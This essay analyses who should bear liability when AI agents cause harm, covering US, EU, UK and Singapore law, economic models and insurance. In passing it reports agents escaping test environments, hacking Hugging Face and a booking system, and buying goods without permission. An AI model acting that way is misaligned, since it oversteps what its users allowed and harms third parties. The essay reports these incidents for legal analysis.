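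The dissent and the 2026 remarks are consistent because the facts differ. In Rytr's case, any deception would have come from customers who chose to deceive, while OpenAI itself set up the tests in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. Most disputes about disclaimers fall between these two cases, because the user has a lawful aim and the agent does something that neither the user nor the provider chose. Ferguson's reasoning about knowledge could extend to such disputes. If a provider's records showed that its agent often sent private information to strangers, the provider would have reason to know of the danger. But Ferguson was writing about customers who break the law, and the FTC has not yet applied his test to a tool that makes mistakes.

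### The FTC's inquiry

Five days after Ferguson's remarks, a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Milwaukee Sun calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The official said the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives. It also planned to make demands of METR, a research group that both companies had hired to investigate incidents involving their agents. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October.

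The inquiry reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents escaped test environments. In earlier cases, the FTC acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. If it applied that approach here, it would ask what the companies did to contain their agents, and a notice telling users to supervise the agents would not excuse them, because no user was involved in the tests. Subpoenas are a way to gather evidence, and the FTC may close the inquiry without accusing anyone.

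Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Calling this a de facto federal standard, as Zweifel-Keegan does, overstates the effect of a remark at an event. But such logs would help the owner as much as the FTC, since they would show she had asked for 40 boxes.

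### California's AB 316

California has turned part of Ferguson's argument into law. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers providers, deploying companies and individual users. In California, it would rule out Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

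The statute doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable, so a claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. A defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others share the fault. If the burgled client sued in California, neither the owner nor the provider could blame the agent. But the provider could blame the owner for giving it the door codes, the owner could blame the provider for making an agent that strangers could easily trick, and both could blame the burglar.

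A provider barred from arguing that its agent acted alone may instead argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. This argument is riskier for the provider because it invites questions about what the provider's tests showed. If OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing as often as California alleges, it would have trouble arguing that the next loss of control was unforeseeable.

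AB 316 also preserves other defences, which should include an exclusion or cap that the user validly accepted. If the owner sued over the gloves, the provider could not argue that the AI acted autonomously, but it hardly needed that argument and would keep the $120 cap. The statute therefore helps third parties most, because they never accepted the terms. A defendant can also still use an instruction to review the agent's work as evidence that the user was partly at fault.

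### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules for agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, who formerly led White House AI policy, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

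On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". This warning to providers did not establish who must compensate whom. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding". Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could enforce these commitments. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, it would probably have to show that a company had misled consumers by breaking a promise.

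Economists often make a similar case for liability. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. But this works only if injured people can sue for roughly what they lost. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost 10,000 subscribers $3,600 each, or $36 million. If all of them sued and won, a valid cap of $120 per person would limit the provider's bill to $1.2 million, about 3% of the loss. Most would never sue over $120, especially if they had to arbitrate individually.

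Lawsuits put more pressure on providers when an agent injures someone or harms a third party, because the cap usually doesn't apply. But the main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts unprompted. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, Stanciuc reports. That is most likely when everyone involved took reasonable care, since a victim might otherwise win a negligence claim.

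### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from October 2026 would directly allocate liability for agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the act would make both developers and operators liable for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law.

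Hawley had said beforehand that AI companies would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. Stanciuc describes the bill's standard for developers as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence. The difference matters to providers because it is much easier to prove that a safeguard was inadequate than to prove that the company knew about the risk and ignored it.

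The bill wouldn't help the cleaning firm's owner, because neither an unwanted order for gloves nor an email her agent sends from her own account is hacking. A user whose agent broke into a supplier's system could be liable, but if the final text matches Hawley's description, only for deploying the agent recklessly. Someone who gave an agent a routine task with ordinary permissions would then have a good defence, but a user who switched off every safeguard and told the agent to get into the system by any means might not.

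Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that standard, the burgled client would not have to show what the provider should have done differently, and the provider could not avoid liability by proving it had warned its users. A discussion draft invites comments before anyone introduces a bill, so its terms may change.

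At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also supported strict liability for developers. He said that state tort law and the FTC's existing powers could hold AI companies accountable too, because judges have long adapted old principles to new situations. The two positions are compatible because existing law may work well against careless companies but leave victims uncompensated when nobody was careless. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China, which makes agreement on any liability bill less likely.

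Other proposals would regulate agents without settling who pays:

- **The Stop Rogue AI Act** would have the US standards agency, NIST, publish standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **A Senate draft from September** would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
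- **The AI AGENT Act**, a draft from Senator Mark Warner, would require agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their users and create an FTC registry of trusted agents.

Published standards could still influence lawsuits. If NIST recommended that agents pause before irreversible actions, a claimant could cite the recommendation as evidence of what a careful provider does. The Senate draft could weaken claimants' cases in California if its override applied to AB 316, though Congress could exempt state liability law from the override.

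The draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) from Senator Warner's office challenges disclaimers most directly in principle. According to its summary, an agent with access to a user's email and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put someone else's interests first. That duty is hard to reconcile with terms in which the provider denies acting for the customer. But a loyal agent can still make mistakes, and the summary doesn't provide for compensation or limit contract terms. The AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, would limit such terms. It and the other bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

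### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules on human oversight, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit. That class covers an agent that sorts applications for a Dublin employer, but normally not one that orders gloves or answers a cleaning firm's email.

The EU AI Act ranks safeguards much as US courts do for product design. A provider of a high-risk system must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. A provider can't skip the first two steps by telling people to check the system's work.

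The system's instructions must also specify its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight, so a disclaimer that only says "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, because training and instructions have worked poorly against that bias in research. The duty to make oversight effective is more demanding, because a provider could breach it by sending a reviewer 200 prompts an hour.

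Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The retired man with the heating agent would therefore have no duties under the Act, but a business using a high-risk agent would have them.

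A provider's wording can matter more under the EU AI Act than in product liability law. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the provider of a general office agent rules out recruitment but an employer uses it to reject applicants, the employer may take over the provider's duties under the Act. But the provider couldn't rely on that exclusion with much confidence if its advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

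These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That duty covers many agents but does not require anyone to supervise them.

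The Act is enforced by public authorities, so it doesn't determine who compensates a victim. Authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, but the money doesn't go to the victim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim must therefore use national law or the Product Liability Directive.

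A breach of the Act can still help a victim in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume a defect if the provider broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The duties on deployers can also count against a business, so an employer that assigned oversight to an untrained intern would struggle to blame the provider alone.

### The UK and Singapore

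The UK has no statute like the AI Act, so its regulators have explained how existing law applies to agents. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use agents with their customers. The CMA told these businesses that they are as responsible for an agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It also advised them to train their agents to follow consumer law, to monitor them and to correct problems quickly.

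The guidance isn't binding, but the consumer law behind it is, and the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that she can't return a faulty kettle. The shop can't defend itself by pointing to a notice under the chat box about verifying important information. It also can't pass its duty to the customer on to the agent's supplier, though it may be able to recover the cost from the supplier under their contract.

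The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, which it presented as early thinking rather than formal guidance. The ICO's main point was that organisations remain responsible for complying with data protection law when they develop or use agents. It also warned that an agent's supply chain can make it hard to tell which company is responsible for which use of personal data.

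If the cleaning firm were in Leeds, UK data protection law would matter more to its owner than any speech about agents. Her clients' addresses and door codes are personal data, and her firm decides how to use them, so the firm must keep them secure. People harmed by a breach of the law have a right to compensation, and the firm can escape liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for what caused the harm. That would be difficult for an owner who let an agent read every door code to answer routine email. The provider could also be liable if it broke its own duties.

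It also matters under UK data protection law whether a person was meaningfully involved in certain important decisions about people. The ICO has long said that merely rubber-stamping a computer's decision doesn't count as meaningful involvement. So if a manager clicks "approve" on 60 rejections of job applicants in 20 minutes, those decisions may still count as automated.

Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and mainly concerns organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises these organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before use, make named people accountable, add technical controls, and give users enough information and training to use agents responsibly.

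The framework gives more practical advice about checking than most official documents. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. Because automation bias can lead people to approve requests carelessly, it also recommends that organisations check over time whether their human oversight works. An organisation following this advice could run a test like Anthropic's, in which professional testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A similar result would show that approval prompts alone were not enough. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, and customers can't sue under it.

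### Whether telling users to check is enough

The table compares the answers. "Deployers" are businesses that use an agent in their work.

| Rule or statement | Legal force | Whom it concerns | Does telling the user to check discharge the company's duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC on deception | Binding statute, explained in guidance | Providers and deployers | No, if the overall message still misleads; a clear limit in the claim itself may be enough |
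| Ferguson's remarks | None | Whoever instructs the agent | Not addressed |
| FTC inquiry | Enforcement, with no findings yet | AI developers | Undecided |
| AB 316 | Binding in California | Providers, deployers and individual users | Not addressed, but the instruction can support an argument about shared fault |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | Developers and users | Probably not, if the developer set no reasonable limits |
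| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Developers | No, because reasonable care would be no defence |
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Providers and deployers | No, because safer design and effective oversight are also required |
| CMA guidance | Guidance on binding law | Deployers | No, when the agent deals with the business's customers |
| ICO report | Early views on binding law | Providers and deployers | No, because the organisation stays responsible |
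| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Mainly deployers | No, because the organisation should also test whether oversight works |

None of these authorities treats telling users to check an agent's work as enough to meet a company's own duties. But several of them are addressing the company using the agent, not the one that wrote the disclaimer. When the CMA tells businesses that they can't blame their agents, it is addressing the cleaning firm as well as large retailers, and the same is true of the ICO. A provider could agree with both regulators and still rely on its responsibility clause, because they describe what the firm owes its clients, not what the provider owes the firm.

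A small business can therefore be liable to its client and still be unable to recover the money from its provider. If the Leeds firm had to pay a client £2,000 for the leaked door codes, it could ask the provider to share the cost. The provider might then rely on its liability cap. The firm would have to show that the cap was unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, and it could not make that argument if a choice of California law kept the Act from applying.

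## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

The Leeds firm could end up paying for a mistake that it had little chance of preventing. Many economists would object because the firm can't reduce that cost and the provider has little reason to improve the agent. Guido Calabresi, a law professor, developed this reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should mainly try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, notes that this led to an influential rule of thumb that the "cheapest cost avoider" should be liable.

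If bargaining cost nothing, people would pay whoever could prevent an accident most cheaply to do so, whatever the liability rule. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that courts should choose the cheapest avoider because bargaining before an accident usually costs too much. A provider and its user have a contract, but they don't negotiate the terms of a $20 subscription.

US courts often use a related formula for negligence, which comes from a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after two men from a tug adjusted her lines. She hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have saved her, but the man in charge of the barge had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank. Hand (1947) wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* that an owner is negligent for not taking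 a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do.

The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but none of the damage from the collision, which the absent bargee couldn't have prevented. By the same reasoning, leaving an agent unattended should count against a user only for losses she would have prevented by watching it. Hand also accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Someone who buys an agent so that she can leave it to work could similarly argue that she shouldn't have to watch it all the time.

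### A month of dangerous requests

A user who receives 60 requests a day from her agent would see 1,800 in a month. If one in 500 is dangerous, that is an average of 3.6 dangerous requests a month. If each one that gets through costs $50, letting them all through would cost an average of $180 a month.

Reviewing every request for 20 seconds would take her ten hours, which costs $200 if her time is worth $20 an hour. If she catches half of the dangerous requests, she prevents $90 of losses. Under Hand's formula, skipping the review is not careless, because it costs more than twice what it saves. An automatic check that catches 90% would prevent $162. If it costs the provider $5 per user each month, the provider is clearly careless to leave it out.

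The answer would change for any part of the risk that only the user can correctly guard against. The cleaning firm's owner knows which spreadsheet contains her clients' door codes, and the provider doesn't. Suppose $12 of the $18 that the check fails to prevent comes from sending that file to strangers, and she can block this with a setting that takes one minute, or 33 cents of her time.

| Precaution | Cost in the first month | Loss prevented | Cost plus remaining loss |
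|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $180 |
| User reviews every request | $200 | $90 | $290 |
| Provider's check | $5 | $162 | $23 |
| Provider's check and full user review | $205 | $171 | $214 |
| Provider's check and the one-minute setting | $5.33 | $174 | $11.33 |

The provider should therefore pay for leaving out the check, and the owner should bear losses that the setting would have prevented. But holding her responsible for those losses is fair only if the provider built the setting and made it easy to find. If the setting was hard to find in a menu, the cheapest precaution would have been for the provider to ask her about sensitive files when she set up the agent.

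Full review can be worthwhile when the stakes are higher. Without the check, full review pays for itself once a dangerous request costs more than about $111. With the check, that threshold rises to about $1,111, because so few dangerous requests reach her. A firm whose agent moves large sums should probably review those payments itself. The case for the check depends less on the assumptions. Even if the check also stopped 1% of harmless requests and each interruption took the user two minutes, these interruptions would add only $12 a month.

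Courts rarely have figures this precise. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that judges should instead put the loss on whoever is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For most agent errors that is the provider, which can measure mistakes across all its users. Calabresi had called the fault system "absurd", but Posner objects that Calabresi offered no better substitute, and cites later research finding that liability for negligence reduces accidents. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, with qualifications, as the way to govern companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run.

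### When a disclaimer changes little

If users knew the true risk, it would hardly matter who was liable. Suppose the check raises an agent's price from $20 to $25 a month and cuts the user's expected losses from $180 to $18. An informed user would choose the agent with the check, because its total cost is $43 rather than $200. If the provider were liable, it would add the $18 to its price, and she would still pay $43. A disclaimer would only move the $18 from the price to her own expected losses.

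The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that, for products generally, fully informed customers would pay for the right amount of safety, so companies would supply it without product liability law. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* agrees that the case for such liability must depend on some market failure.

One such failure is that users may underestimate the risk. Suppose an unchecked agent does work worth $100 a month and causes average losses of $180, but users expect losses of only $20. If the agent's price is $20 a month, they expect to be $60 better off, but on average they will be $100 worse off. They might still pay $5 for the check, since they would expect it to save them $18. But they would refuse to pay $30 for it, even though it would save them $162 on average. A provider that added the check anyway would lose customers to a cheaper, more dangerous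 rival.

Making providers liable would correct this. The unchecked agent would have to cost $200, and the one with the $30 check would cost $68. Users could choose the safer agent by comparing prices, without knowing the error rates.

*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) reached the same conclusion for competitive markets in which buyers underestimate their losses. It also found that negligence, or even no liability, can work better if sellers have enough market power, because high prices offset buyers' tendency to buy too much of a risky product. This exception might matter for agents, since a few companies make the leading ones, but $20 subscriptions and Meta's free agent suggest those companies still compete hard for users.

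### The case for making users responsible

Users choose the agent's goal, the accounts it can reach and the money it can spend. They also know things about their work that no provider could learn cheaply. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* gives the example of a stockbroking firm that uses a general-purpose AI model. The firm has a compliance team and knows the rules for its business, so it can probably avoid breaking securities law more cheaply than the model's developer.

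Protecting users completely would also encourage careless delegation. As Schäfer and Schönenberger point out, a victim who expects full compensation gains nothing by taking care. The cleaning firm's owner would have no financial reason to spend even one minute protecting the door codes. She could also tell her agent to buy the cheapest gloves from unknown sellers, keep the savings when the gloves arrived and recover her losses from the provider when they didn't.

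Provider liability would raise prices for careful users. Suppose 90 of every 100 subscribers use an agent for their calendars and face $2 a month in expected losses, while the other ten let it handle payments and face $162. If the provider covers these losses by charging everyone the average, calendar users pay $18 to cover a $2 risk, and some of them will cancel. Under a responsibility clause, each group bears its own risk. Freedom of contract also supports such a clause, since an adult may reasonably prefer a cheap agent without protection, just as travellers buy non-refundable tickets.

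Small developers could suffer most. If the check costs $600,000 a year to build and maintain, a company with 10,000 users pays $5 per user each month, while one with 200 users pays $250, which is more than the check saves. Someone who publishes free code has no revenue to cover losses and can't monitor how people use it. Herbosch, writing for the legal site Lawfare, adds that early versions of a technology may lead to improvements that benefit everyone later. Developers can't charge today's users for those benefits, so heavy liability could delay or stop useful products.

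Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends user responsibility on the basis of Promise Theory, which studies systems whose parts make their own decisions, rather than economics. Its "Downstream Principle" makes the recipient of a service responsible for choosing to accept it. Burgess argues that once a user accepts the terms, responsibility for safe use passes to the user, and the provider keeps only an unavoidable responsibility for "serious bugs". Burgess acknowledges that people often agree to terms with little thought, and that evidence of negligence could shift the blame.

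The owner could have refused to use the agent, but that would have meant giving up all its benefits to avoid one bad order. Burgess's argument leaves out whether someone else could have prevented the order by giving up much less. It also makes whoever builds an agent responsible for acting on the model's replies, so it doesn't clearly put the whole loss on the owner.

The economic arguments are convincing for choices that users understand. They are much weaker for errors such as the glove order, because the owner's knowledge of her business doesn't help her predict when the software will add a zero. The argument from lower prices also depends on users knowing what risk they are accepting in return. If providers sold the same agent at one price with a $120 cap and at a higher price with full cover, a user's choice of the cheaper version would be much better evidence of consent.

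### The case for making providers responsible

Herbosch considers developers generally best placed to prevent harm, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through their prices. Herbosch would also hold well-informed users responsible. Haykel (2025) takes a similar view of developers in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. In one of Haykel's examples, *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler had logged OpenAI's agent Operator into his grocery account, and it spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before making purchases. Fowler could have kept it out of his account, but only OpenAI could have fixed the safeguard for every user.

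Users also can't forbid methods they never imagined. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A provider can build in a general rule against hacking with far less effort than it would take for millions of users to each remember to add one.

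Haykel suggests making it easier for victims to prove their case. If a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or good industry practice, the court would presume the developer was liable unless the developer proved otherwise. This would help victims most where the provider holds the evidence, but it depends on standards that the industry has barely begun to agree on.

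### Sharing the loss

Splitting every loss equally weakens both sides' reasons to take care. If the provider always paid half, a $60 precaution that prevented $100 of harm would save it only $50, so it would skip the precaution. The user would have the same reason to skip one. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that a split works better if it depends on what each side did. For example, the provider could be strictly liable unless the user had failed to take a reasonable precaution. The owner would then have good reason to use the one-minute setting, and the provider to build the check.

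*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division by type of risk. The provider would answer for actions outside the user's authorisation and for failing to keep logs, and the user for unlawful instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would bear the cost of Fowler's eggs, but the owner could bear her own loss if she had dismissed a clear warning about sharing door codes.

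Economic models suggest that the best split of liability between makers and users depends on how people respond to it. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives an example in which a maker can sell a basic system that needs human help 60% of the time or a better one that needs it 20% of the time. The better system has lower total costs, even though its users are less attentive. If users bear all the harm, the maker earns 11 from the basic system and 7 from the better one, so it sells the basic one. If the maker bears all the harm, it loses 1 on the basic system and earns 1 on the better one, so it sells the better one.

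But the maker could then earn 2 by raising its price until a quarter of the users dropped out. Their leaving is a loss in this model, because the system is safer than a person working alone. Provider liability can therefore improve an agent while keeping some people from using it.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models professionals who use AI to advise clients. It finds that making the professional liable is better only if liability leads them to check the AI's work and checking is critical. Otherwise, the developer should be liable. Users can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, and in the paper's model only liability gives it a reason to invest. As the technology improves, checking matters less and the case for developer liability gets stronger. Professional testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, which suggests that ordinary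 users wouldn't check well enough either, although people who had to pay for their mistakes might try harder.

A user's limited wealth also matters when the victim is an outsider. De Chiara and colleagues describe an earlier model by Hay and Spier in which users bear the loss and the manufacturer pays whatever they can't. If a user had $25,000 and a burglary victim's injuries cost $600,000, the agent's provider would pay $575,000. This protects the victim and gives the provider a reason to prevent the worst accidents, while the user still has a reason to be careful because they could lose the full $25,000. Kim proposes strict liability to third parties, which would go further.

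### Insurance

Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular cost. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies his reasoning to most companies that train or deploy AI. This reasoning fits a provider with a million subscribers better than a developer with 200.

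Users could buy the insurance instead, and the premium might correct their beliefs about risk. An insurer that expected $180 a month in losses from an unchecked agent and $18 from a checked one would charge very different prices. A user who had guessed $20 for the unchecked agent would see her error before she chose. The insurer could also offer a discount for protecting the door codes, and have her pay the first part of any loss to keep her careful. But it can set accurate premiums only if it knows how often each agent fails, and providers hold most of that information.

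Many insurers, however, are adding AI exclusions to general liability and professional policies, and most of the insurance brokers' clients haven't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. The cleaning firm's owner might therefore accept the provider's responsibility clause believing that her business policy covers the risk, and discover after the burglary that it doesn't.

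New companies hope to cover AI risks that other insurers exclude. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and use its own money to cover the remaining risk. An insurer like this could sometimes be the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, since it would pay for every dangerous action it missed. This would help businesses that can afford it, but probably not an individual with a $20 subscription.

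*Delegation Rights* suggests that lawmakers might also require providers of high-risk agents to buy insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside for claims. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme for physical injuries, modelled on workers' compensation for workplace accidents. Victims would receive fixed benefits through an agency and give up their state tort claims. Payment might be quicker and more certain than in a lawsuit, but Posner warns that workers' compensation may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Logue reaches a different conclusion for AI that gives financial or legal advice, so the scheme would not cover the owner's gloves.
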